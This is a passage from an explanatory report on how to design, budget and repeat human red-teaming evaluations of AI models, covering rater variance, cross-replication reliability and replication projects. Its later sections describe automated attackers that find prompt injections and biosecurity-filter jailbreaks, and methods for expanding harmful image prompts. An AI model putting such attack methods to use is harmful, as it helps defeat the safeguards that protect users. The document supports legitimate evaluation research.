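These simulations made an important simplification by drawing every rating independently, as if each came from a new person. In practice one person rates many items, and a strict person is strict on all of them. The simulations therefore divided the rater variance in the formula by NR when they should have divided it by the number of people. Both research teams later addressed this problem.

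Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026) repeated the analysis with resampled real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one version they drew raters separately for each item, which ignores who gave which rating. In another they drew a set of raters and kept each rater's ratings together across all items. They could do this with DICES-350 because every rater had judged every conversation.

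At 5,000 ratings, grouping each rater's answers together raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, just below the significance threshold. When the difference between the models was smaller, 25,000 ratings were enough to reach significance if the researchers ignored which rater gave each answer, but no budget they tried, up to 50,000 ratings, was enough once they tracked this.

The effect was larger for the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. When the researchers resampled whole batches with their raters, the necessary budget rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings on four measures, including accuracy, and to 1,000 on three others. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only certain budgets. If the true requirement rose from between 250 and 500 ratings to between 1,000 and 2,500, the increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

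The follow-up recommends more raters per item, but one rating per item was still the best choice for accuracy on the batched comments. A likely explanation is that each new batch had new raters, so adding items also added raters. The same thing happens in the design with 100 raters who each judge 30 conversations.

### The case for more items

The best evidence for collecting fewer ratings per item across more items comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including one human translation for each language pair. Three translators rated each of 181 documents, which produced almost 140,000 ratings of short passages.

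The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and compared the studies in pairs. A pair counted as stable if every significant difference between systems in the first study went in the same direction in the second. This test is strict, because a single reversal fails it, and it measures roughly what a second red team would want to know.

Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents. How translations were assigned to raters mattered even more. For English–German, stability roughly doubled when one translator judged all the systems' versions of the same document, compared with random assignment, because the translator's strictness cancels out when the systems are compared.

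Riley and colleagues also tested correcting for raters' strictness after the scores were collected, by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This helped most when different raters had judged different systems, so it can partly repair a badly designed study. It also removes the overall level of the scores, so a red team could use it to rank models but not to estimate an unsafe rate.

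The study has limits as a guide for red teaming. It could not test more than three ratings per item, its raters were experienced professionals, and it considered only rankings. Its two language pairs also had opposite results on how to divide the work. The German rankings were more stable when all raters had equal shares, while the Chinese rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares combined with training to reduce differences between raters.

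### Why the recommendations conflict

Much of the conflict comes from the measures. Mean absolute error and total variation score a model on how closely it reproduces the human ratings of each item, and a few ratings give a poor estimate of how people rate an item. Suppose human and model ratings of an item both have a standard deviation of 0.3. Model A has the right average for the item, and model B's average is off by 0.1. With one human rating and one rating from each model, the expected errors are 0.339 for A and 0.348 for B, a gap of 0.009. With 100 of each, the errors are 0.034 and 0.100, a gap of 0.066, about seven times as large.

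With a simple average, the number of ratings per item doesn't change the expected gap between two systems. If raters call 20% of one system's replies unsafe and 15% of another's, the expected gap is 5 points whether each reply has one rating or 100. Extra ratings only reduce noise, and extra items usually reduce it more. An attack success rate is a simple average, so the case for 100 ratings per item mostly doesn't apply to it.

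The best split also depends on the task. In the simulations, models were judged on how well they matched human ratings, and each model also supplied K answers per item, so a larger K improved the data on the models as well as on the people. In Riley's study and most red teaming, the systems instead produce text that people judge. Homan and colleagues outline how to adapt their method to this case by simulating the ratings that each model's outputs receive.

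Study design explains the rest of the difference in results. In Riley's best studies, the same person judged every system, which removed most of the rater variance and left differences between documents as the main source of noise. The follow-up by Pandita and colleagues drew new raters for the simulated models, so differences in rater strictness could not cancel out in the same way.

Even when the goal is to study disagreement between raters, a fixed budget may be better spent on more items than on more ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few ratings predict the answers of a larger panel. On real data, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 14. A second rating of the same item was useful, but a third added less than half as much as the second.

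A red team that wants to know which of two models is safer therefore does best to start with one to three ratings on each of many items, with the same people judging both models. A team that publishes a model's rate of unsafe responses needs many different raters, but they don't all have to see the same items. Dozens of ratings per item make sense for studying how opinions differ on particular conversations, such as the DICES example that Black and White raters judged differently.

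A team with several of these aims can split its budget. For instance, it can divide 3,000 ratings between 900 items with two ratings each and 40 items with 30 each. The smaller set shows how people disagree and provides estimates of the three variances for planning the next study.

### What the designs cost

The analysis so far has treated items as free, but an attacker has to produce each one. For the two original designs, the table uses $1.70 per crowd attack, the middle of the range that Anthropic paid in 2022. Crowdworkers earn $20 an hour and experts $150, so at the two minutes per rating assumed earlier, a rating costs 67 cents from a crowdworker and $5 from an expert. Each rater also attends a 90-minute calibration session, paid at the same hourly rate.

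| | 1,000 items, 3 raters | 100 items, 30 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | $1,700 | $170 |
| Crowd ratings and calibration | $2,090 | $2,900 |
| **Total with crowdworkers** | **$3,790** | **$3,070** |
| Expert ratings and calibration | $15,675 | $21,750 |
| **Total with experts** | **$17,375** | **$21,920** |

The 100-item design costs less with crowdworkers because it needs fewer attacks, but more with experts because 30 of them must be calibrated. Each of the 30 raters would work for little more than three hours, compared with 33 hours for each rater in the three-rater design.

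When the same raters judge both systems, so that strictness cancels, the cheapest number of ratings per item is

K = √[(cost of an attack / cost of a rating) × (σ²(residual)/σ²(item))].

With the variances used above, the best number of raters per attack is about 2 when crowdworkers write and rate the attacks. It rises to 18 if a specialist spends an hour on each attack at $150 and crowdworkers rate the result, because an expensive attack is worth judging carefully. If the ratings also need an expert and cost $25 each, the best number falls to 3.

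A team should also work out in advance how small a difference it needs to detect. Miller recommends this calculation, called power analysis, before any evaluation. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8. For a difference of 2 percentage points, such as 20% against 18%, that is about 0.7 points.

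In the example, detecting a difference of 2 points with one rating per item takes 5,880 items and about $13,900 per system, including attacks and ratings. With two ratings per item, it takes 4,116 items and $12,500. The cost rises to $13,100 with three ratings and $22,600 with ten. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take only a quarter as many items. Many red teaming studies with a few hundred conversations per model can therefore detect only large differences, however carefully they rate the conversations.

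A team can estimate the variances these calculations require by running a pilot in which several people rate the same items. To estimate the rater variance, the team divides the residual variance by the number of items and subtracts the result from the variance between raters' averages. With ten raters, the typical error of this estimate is almost half its value, so the team should also repeat the calculations with higher and lower values before it fixes the budget. Three raters are too few for a useful estimate.

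Repeating prompts can be a cheap way to add data. The AI system's replies vary at random, so repeating a prompt gives new information. Each new reply needs a rating, but nobody has to write a new attack. In an example from Miller, prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Scoring two replies per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and scoring six reduces it by five-ninths. No number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the team still has the same prompts.

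### What simulated noise leaves out

In the simulations, the worse model is a good model with random errors added across all items. Real models often fail on particular kinds of request instead. One model might be safer than another on almost everything and still give dangerous instructions whenever a request mentions a particular medicine. If such requests make up 2% of the possible items, a sample of six has an 11% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 20 has a 33% chance. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. Having 100 people rate each of the six items would not make that sample any more likely to include one.

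Pandita and colleagues acknowledge in *Forest vs Tree* that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check their results with newly collected data, which their laboratory could not afford. Homan and colleagues write that their simulator is not meant to capture the complexity of real models' predictions. Their budgets are therefore best understood as the number of ratings needed to detect evenly spread noise of a chosen size.

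A team that has kept every rater's answers from an earlier evaluation can run a more realistic test. It can draw items and raters at random from those answers, keeping each rater's answers together, and count how often a smaller or differently divided study would have ranked the real models in the same order. The result holds only for the kinds of attack and the rater pool in that data.

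## Repeating an evaluation with other people or at a later date

To find out what different people would have said, or what the same people would say a year later, a team has to ask them, because resampling old answers can't show either. The cheapest way is to have a second group of raters score the saved conversations, as the two phishing teams could do. Since the conversations are the same, neither the attackers nor the model can explain a difference in the scores.

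### Cross-replication reliability

Wong and colleagues call the agreement between two such groups cross-replication reliability. They measure it with cross-kappa, an extension of Cohen's kappa that only compares ratings from different groups. The team pairs each rating of a conversation from one group with each rating of the same conversation from the other, and calculates the share of pairs that disagree, dₒ. It then pairs ratings across all conversations, whether or not they match, to find the disagreement expected by chance, dₑ. Cross-kappa is

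κₓ = 1 − dₒ / dₑ.

Suppose the two phishing teams' raters judge the same 200 conversations. Team A's raters call 15% of them successful attacks, and Team B's call 10%. By chance alone, a rater from A and a rater from B would disagree on 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 22% of conversations. If they actually disagree on 14%, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.36.

Whether 0.36 is low depends on how well each group agrees internally, since raters who barely agree with their colleagues can't agree much with outsiders either. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities:

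normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

With reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, the normalised value is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

Suppose a team perfectly repeats a study with a reliability of 0.3. The new raters agree with the old ones as well as the old ones agreed among themselves, so cross-kappa is 0.3. The normalised value is 0.3 / √(0.3 × 0.3) = 1. A low normalised value suggests that the two groups judge the conversations differently, whereas a low cross-kappa may only reflect disagreement within each group.

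However, two groups can have a high normalised value and still report different attack success rates. In the phishing example, the five-point gap between the groups adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected disagreement of 0.22, which lowers cross-kappa by about 1%. Two groups could therefore score close to 1 even though one reports a rate 50% higher than the other's, so a team needs to compare the rates as well.

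### The same videos in three cities

Wong and colleagues tested the method on nearly four million judgments about 38,499 short videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest used the same platform and form. They selected the emotions they saw in each video from a list of 30, or selected "unsure". At most two people in each city rated each video. The table gives the reliability within each city, then cross-kappa for each pair of cities, with the normalised value in brackets.

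| Emotion | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City and Budapest | Kuala Lumpur and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.96) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
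| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.19) |

Raters in different cities agreed well in their judgments of love and sadness, but not of contentment. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well with one another about contentment, but their agreement with raters in the other two cities was no better than chance. A study run only in Kuala Lumpur would have reported a reliability of 0.64 with no sign of a problem. Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on all 31 labels.

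Across the 31 labels, the median normalised value was 0.86 between Mexico City and Budapest, 0.74 between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48 between Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. A successful repeat in a second country is therefore weak evidence that a repeat in a third would succeed. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) also analysed a fourth group, with raters from many countries, whose internal agreement was 0.13, lower than in any of the three cities.

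The normalised value becomes unreliable when a group's own agreement is close to zero. For "shame", reliability in Mexico City was 0.02, and the normalised value with Kuala Lumpur was 2.31, which makes no sense as a measure of similarity. Evaluations of rare harms often produce kappas this low. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals and the effect of very rare labels to future work, so for now a team should publish cross-kappa and both groups' reliabilities alongside the normalised value.

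### ReproHum's attempt to repeat old studies

Teams usually can't repeat another team's human evaluation. The best evidence comes from ReproHum, a project in which 20 partner laboratories rerun published human evaluations of language systems, such as ratings of computer-written summaries. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found 177 candidate papers published between 2018 and 2022 at a leading conference and in a leading journal. They excluded 61, for example because the study needed highly specialised participants or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 were repeatable from public information, because most left out basic details.

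The researchers wrote to the 116 papers' authors, and 39% replied. After several rounds of questions, the researchers had complete information for experiments from only 15 papers, or 13%. Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often been students at the time and had moved on without keeping the files.

Expert red teaming would probably be harder to repeat. The three psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies would have failed ReproHum's first screening both because they cost an estimated $27,000 and because they needed specialised participants.

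The project then chose six experiments to repeat and found mistakes in every one. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe several that could easily occur in a safety evaluation:

- One published script would have shown raters the second system's output twice and the third system's never. The original authors said that they had introduced the error after the experiment, while documenting their code. A second team that trusted the script would have tested the wrong systems.
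- Some code kept only the last error that a rater had marked in each sentence, so sentences with several errors appeared to have one.
- One form asked raters to type scores for several sentences as a list separated by commas. Some people entered two scores for three sentences.
- One team discarded ratings that were too far from the others, using a much stricter cutoff than usual. If four raters give scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0, this kind of rule can remove the 0, which makes agreement look better. In a safety evaluation, the discarded rating could come from the only person who noticed the harm.

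These problems forced ReproHum to change its design. It now corrects and standardises each experiment and has it run twice, instead of comparing a new run with the original. The new design can show whether the corrected procedure gives stable results, but not whether the published result was right.

### How far the results moved

In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated a study in which three people ranked explanations of why a claim was true or false. For each of 40 claims, three new raters ranked one explanation written by humans and two written by models. A rank of 1 was best, and ties were allowed.

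| Explanation | Average rank, original | Average rank, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by humans | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Model trained to explain and check claims together | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Model trained to explain claims separately | 1.89 | 2.03 |

The order of the explanations stayed the same, and the gaps between their average ranks barely changed. All three averages rose, probably because the new raters gave fewer ties. Without ties, the three ranks always average 2, and every tie lowers that average. Loakman and Lin instead describe the rise as worse rankings.

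Individual explanations matched less well, with a correlation of 0.54 between their average ranks in the two studies. Agreement among the raters within each study was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for the original ratings of these 40 claims and 0.35 for the new ones. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three such raters have reliabilities of about 0.53 and 0.62, so even a perfect repeat should give a correlation of only about √(0.53 × 0.62), or 0.57, which is close to the observed value.

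Other repeats went less well. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluent a language model's text was. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants, and their own participants were more likely than the original ones to prefer one system's response over another's. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat that covered only one of the original study's two language pairs, English–German, because the team couldn't find skilled raters for English–Chinese.

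ReproHum's partners report such results through shared tasks, in which many teams work on the same problem. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) reports that by May 2025, five years of shared tasks had produced several hundred pairs of original and repeated scores, nearly all from human evaluations.

To compare repeats of different studies, Loakman and Lin use the coefficient of variation, which Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, borrowed from measurement science. It is the standard deviation of the results divided by their mean, corrected for small samples. For two results, it is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their average. The three ranks in the table have coefficients of 6.5%, 8.5% and 7.1%.

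This measure is a poor fit for attack success rates. If two teams report success rates of 15% and 10%, the coefficient is about 40%. If they report the same results as failure rates of 85% and 90%, it is about 6%. Readers can compare coefficients only if the evaluations count the same outcome and have similar rates.

One repeat is also not enough to estimate how much results usually vary. With two normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it. With five results, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A close match between two runs is encouraging but could easily be luck.

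### A repeat that matched almost perfectly

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, February 2026) shows that people's judgments can be highly reproducible. Crowdworkers rated how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops perishing after a drought, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 items.

Kamath and colleagues then had 30 new people rate 30 of the items, and another 30 people rate the same items with slightly different instructions. The rank correlation between the new and original average ratings was 0.98 in the first repeat and 0.97 in the second. They also found no statistically significant differences between the distributions of answers.

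Individuals still disagreed, especially about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. The averages were stable because such differences largely cancel out, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The table shows the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups from the same population.

| Reliability of one rating | Two groups of 3 raters | Two groups of 30 raters |
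|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

A correlation of 0.98 requires individual ratings with a reliability of only about 0.62. If three of the same people rated each item, as in many safety evaluations, the correlation would be about 0.83.

Inel and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks with much lower agreement. In five tasks, 15 crowdworkers per video judged which people, places, events and organisations were relevant to short news broadcasts. The researchers compared three rounds, at least three months apart. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44, but the averages from any two rounds correlated at 0.85 to 0.91. Some of this stability may come from people taking part more than once, which the rules allowed.

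### Why safety ratings may be less stable

As with the psychiatrists' scores, the range of the items affects the result, and Kamath's events ranged from very unlikely to very likely. Suppose individual answers to an item have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the average of 30 people's answers has a standard error of 4. If the items' true averages have a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected correlation between two groups is 900 / (900 + 16), or 0.98. If the items are all borderline and their true averages have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the expected correlation falls to 64 / (64 + 16), or 0.80. In red teaming, borderline conversations often determine the attack success rate.

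Like ICC(3,1), a correlation is unaffected by a change in overall strictness, which could push many more conversations past the cutoff for a successful attack. Kamath's comparison of distributions offers some protection against this. But with about 30 people in each group, the test detects a difference on a single item only if the groups' cumulative shares differ by at least about 36 percentage points somewhere on the scale. It could fail to detect a difference on an item that 40% of one group and 70% of the other rated above the midpoint.

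The answers to each of Kamath's items also clustered around a single value. Safety ratings can instead split by group, and the average then depends on who is in the pool. In DICES, 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, 53% would call it unsafe, but in a pool that was 10% Black and 90% White, the figure would fall to 39% and the majority verdict would change.

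Kamath's new participants only rated fixed text, so their consistency doesn't show whether new attackers would find the same failures.

### What changes with time

Raters can change their minds without any change in the outside world. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) note that people sometimes disagree with themselves over time, though they don't measure how often. The effect can be large, as it was for the pathologists who repeated only 53% of their own borderline diagnoses.

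A team can measure this by asking the same raters to judge some conversations again after a few weeks, mixed with new ones so they are less likely to remember their answers. Suppose reliability is 0.3 between different raters and 0.7 between one rater's scores on two occasions. Then 30% of the variation comes from real differences between conversations, 40% from raters' lasting views and habits, and 30% from inconsistency within each person. Clearer rules or more time per item might reduce this inconsistency. Asking 20 crowdworkers to judge 50 conversations again would cost $670 at the 67 cents per rating assumed earlier.

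The people on a platform change too. Inel and colleagues analysed a task in which at least 68 new crowdworkers a week classified the same 20 product reviews. Over five weeks, agreement (alpha) was 0.41, 0.33, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.36, although the platform, instructions and required qualifications stayed the same. A team that ran the task only in the first week would have reported about twice the agreement of a team that ran it only in the fourth.

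The meaning of an item can change over longer periods. Two groups repeated the older study of 353 word pairs in 2019. Their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with each other, but only at 0.87 and 0.84 with the original ratings from almost 20 years earlier. Some pairs, such as "Maradona" and "football" or "Arafat" and "peace", scored high in the original study and very low in both later ones. The researchers also changed the platform and the kind of rater, so time is probably only part of the explanation. But a phrase that raters recognise as a threat or an insult today could mean little to raters in 2046.

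When the policy changes between evaluations, raters may answer differently because they are correctly following the new rules. A team can separate this effect from other causes by giving half of the new raters the old policy and half the new one. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the policy, and the difference between the original raters and the new raters who used the old policy measures the effect of everything else.

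An evaluation is harder to repeat once the developer has withdrawn the tested version of the model. A second team can rate the saved conversations again, but it can't attack the model again or find out how often the saved prompts would work. Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have interrupted any outside team halfway through an evaluation. Open-weight models are a safer choice for a study of reproducibility because anyone can download and keep their files.

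Attackers learn new methods between evaluations, which can make a newer model look worse than it is. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time against an old model in 2025 and 12% of the time against its successor in 2026. The successor seems slightly weaker. But if the 2026 attackers also try the old model and succeed 18% of the time, the successor is safer by 6 percentage points against the same people, and attacks on the old model have become 8 points more successful since 2025. Including one old model in every new round costs extra, but without it a team can't tell whether a change in the success rate comes from the model or the attackers.

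### Crowdworkers who answer with AI

Crowdworkers paid by the task can save time by pasting a conversation into a chatbot and submitting its verdict. This can make an evaluation look *more* reproducible. Suppose human raters have a kappa of 0.30 with one another, and also with a chatbot that always gives the same answer. If 30% of raters use that chatbot, both raters in 9% of pairs submit its verdict and agree completely, so kappa rises to

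0.91 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.36.

If a second group contains the same share of chatbot users, cross-kappa is also 0.36 and the normalised value is 1. The repeat looks perfect, although nearly a third of the "human" ratings came from one chatbot. If the developer updates the chatbot between the two runs, the ratings could change for a reason unrelated to the human raters.

In Kamath's study, the researchers asked eight AI models for 30 answers to each item and compared them with the human ratings. The models rarely chose the middle of the scale, and their answers to the same item almost always varied less than people's. If answers in a later run vary much less, or far fewer fall in the middle, the raters may have used AI, though clearer instructions could also make people agree more. The comparison doesn't show how common AI use is among crowdworkers. To investigate further, a team could have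 a small group rate the same conversations under supervision and compare the two sets of answers.

Attackers can also use chatbots to write their prompts. A worker who asks a chatbot for ten ways to request a phishing email may produce more attacks per hour than one who invents them, but the evaluation then partly measures how well one model can attack another.

### Choosing what to repeat

Belz uses an ancient neck ring in the British Museum to show how to separate the causes of variation between measurements. Museum staff weighed it twice on pocket scales in 2021 and got 87.47 g and 87.37 g. They got 88.1 g both times on bench scales. Records from before conservators removed dirt and corrosion in 1991 give 92 g. The result varied by at most 0.1 g when nothing was changed, by about 0.7 g when the scales changed, and by more than 4 g when the ring itself changed.

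Belz therefore recommends first repeating a measurement under the same conditions to find out how much it varies, and then changing selected conditions. The table applies this to red teaming.

| What the team repeats | What it keeps the same | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by the same people, weeks later | Conversations and rules | Raters' inconsistency with themselves |
| Ratings by new people from the same pool | Conversations, rules and date | The effect of which individuals were hired |
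| Ratings by people from another pool | Conversations, rules and date | Differences in background or training |
| Ratings by new people a year later | Conversations, rules and recruitment method | Changes in the pool or in people's standards |
| Replies to saved prompts | Model version, settings and raters | Random variation in the model's replies |
| Attacks by new people | Instructions, model version and raters | Differences between attackers |
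| Attacks by the same people, later | Instructions, model version and raters | Learning, as well as fatigue or boredom |

Results vary somewhat even when nothing changes, and the team has to subtract this variation from each comparison. Belz measures the effect of a change as the difference between the variation with and without it. However, when causes are independent, their variances add up. If results have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points when nothing changes and 5 points with new raters, the new raters contribute √(5² − 3²) = 4 points, not the 2 points found by subtracting the standard deviations.

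If a team repeats an evaluation and changes every condition at once, it learns how much the published result might change but not why. That is useful to a reader who only wants to know how much to trust the result, but a developer who wants to improve the evaluation needs to change one condition at a time.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of a human red teaming exercise, with new attackers following the same instructions against the same version of a model and the same raters judging the results. The closest substitutes repeat only part of the work. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 existing attacks again, and the organisers of APort Vault replayed saved attacks against a modified system. Neither shows whether a new group of people would come up with similar attacks.

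A team could run a basic test of reproducibility for about $6,100, paying $1.70 per attack and 67 cents for each of two ratings per conversation. It would recruit two separate groups of 100 crowdworkers, have each person make ten attacks on the same open-weight model, and mix all 2,000 conversations before rating. If about 35% of attacks succeed and workers' personal success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the two groups' success rates would differ by no more than about six points 95% of the time if only chance were involved. The team could save the model and recruit a third group a year later to see whether attackers had changed.

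## Replacing part of the human work with models

A model can replace the human attackers or the human raters, and each substitution needs its own evidence. A real failure counts even if a weak attacker found it, but a rater's judgments are useful only if most of them are correct.

### Automated attackers against people

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the widest gap between human and automated attackers. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text). GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defending models. It earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the prompt-injection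 contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

The scenarios were different from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes the result more convincing. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tries each side had, and a difference in the number of tries could produce such a gap by itself. If every try had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 14 tries per scenario would succeed in 13% of scenarios, and one with 182 tries would succeed in 84%.

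Anthropic has reported similar results for Anvil, an automated attacker built on its model Claude. In a bounty on a biosecurity filter, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Within 48 hours, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

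Comparing seven weeks with two days exaggerates the difference in effort, because 430 hours is less than eleven weeks of full-time work for one person, and an automated system can run many attacks at once. In another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. This 235-fold difference is based on only one discovery by each side. If discoveries came at random at a constant rate per request, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from 6 to about 9,200. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient on this task, but the 235-fold estimate is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

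*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest public dataset, which covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles hosted by the company Dreadnode. Users solved 69.5% of the puzzles they attacked with at least some automation and 47.6% of those they attacked by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles.

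The users chose their own methods, and the few who wrote programs were probably more skilled or more determined. The researchers also had to infer who had used automation. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which meant that a person who gave up after three tries counted as a manual attacker. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison partly measures persistence.

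People who solved a puzzle by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who wrote a program. Mulla and colleagues point out that this difference, too, is partly a selection effect, since people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that the average contest entrant's performance is a poor guide to what a skilled person can do, and notes that automated attempts cost far less than human ones.

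### What an automated attack costs

One of the few dollar comparisons between human and AI testers comes from testing computer networks, not AI models. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), an AI system confirmed 31 weaknesses in a practice network, at a cost of $112.40. A junior human tester would need an estimated 8 to 16 hours for similar coverage, or $1,200 to $2,400 at $150 an hour. The paper calls the comparison illustrative because no human tester did the work and the network was deliberately vulnerable.

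The program that organised the model's work made a large difference. Without it, the same model cost $148.60 and found only 18 weaknesses. If building such a program cost $20,000 and each run saved $1,700 in human labour, it would pay for itself after 12 runs. Hiring people is therefore the better choice for a single evaluation, but a developer that tests every new model will soon recover the expense.

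### Repeatability and coverage

Unlike a person, a saved automated attacker can run again a year later in exactly the same state. Repeating its training is harder. When *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for varied attacks, some training runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison because the company keeps GPT-Red internal to stop criminals from using it.

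Technical faults can also be mistaken for results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks on one piece of vulnerable software, 100 by each of four models. An earlier draft reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time, but an audit later showed that the provider's servers had been overloaded and that no model had refused. Human red teamers would probably have noticed that the service was down.

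An automated attacker, like a set of replayed attacks, is a poor test of a model trained to resist it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but an attacker that uses different methods could succeed much more often.

Automated attackers can also produce a narrow range of attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best model trained with rewards for success. For some unfamiliar goals, every attacker had a success rate of zero because an earlier step had rewritten the goal too heavily. Someone who saw only the zero might conclude that the target was safe.

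People can know things about a harm that a program may not, but collecting that knowledge is slow. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups attacked a model in 45-minute sessions. They made 82 attempts, about 5.5 per person-hour, and 52 succeeded. They gave effort the highest score on a standard workload questionnaire, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early.

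### Expanding prompts written by people

Hybrid methods are designed to get more out of each human idea. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) presents Seed2Harvest, a method from Google DeepMind and several universities for testing image-generation models. It focuses on prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe or biased pictures. For example, one model showed only Muslims when people asked it for "Friday prayers".

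*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps of an earlier version. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public contest, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and sorted the participants' descriptions of how their prompts worked into seven strategies. Four language models then each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy, and a program kept the four most dissimilar of the 20. This would have produced 28 new prompts per original, or 28,000 in all, but the models refused some requests, which left 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months.

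The new prompts mentioned 535 different places, compared with 58 in the originals. Some increase was expected, because the new set was 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies was to change the location. Shannon entropy is a better comparison because it also accounts for how evenly the places appear. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from 39 equally common places to 179. That is still a large gain, but only about half the ninefold increase in the raw count.

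It is less clear whether the new prompts worked as well as the human ones. The researchers ran three automatic classifiers on the images. Two flagged a smaller share as unsafe for the new prompts than for the human ones (31% against 41%, and 12% against 18%), but the third flagged a larger share (36% against 15%). The comparison favoured the human prompts, because contestants had chosen which images to submit.

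Two of the three classifiers specialise in sexual content. They flagged 31% and 41% of the images made from prompts in the "bias" category, but a nudity detector can't detect whether a picture of Friday prayers relies on a stereotype. People therefore still had to rate the cultural harms, which were the main reason for involving them.

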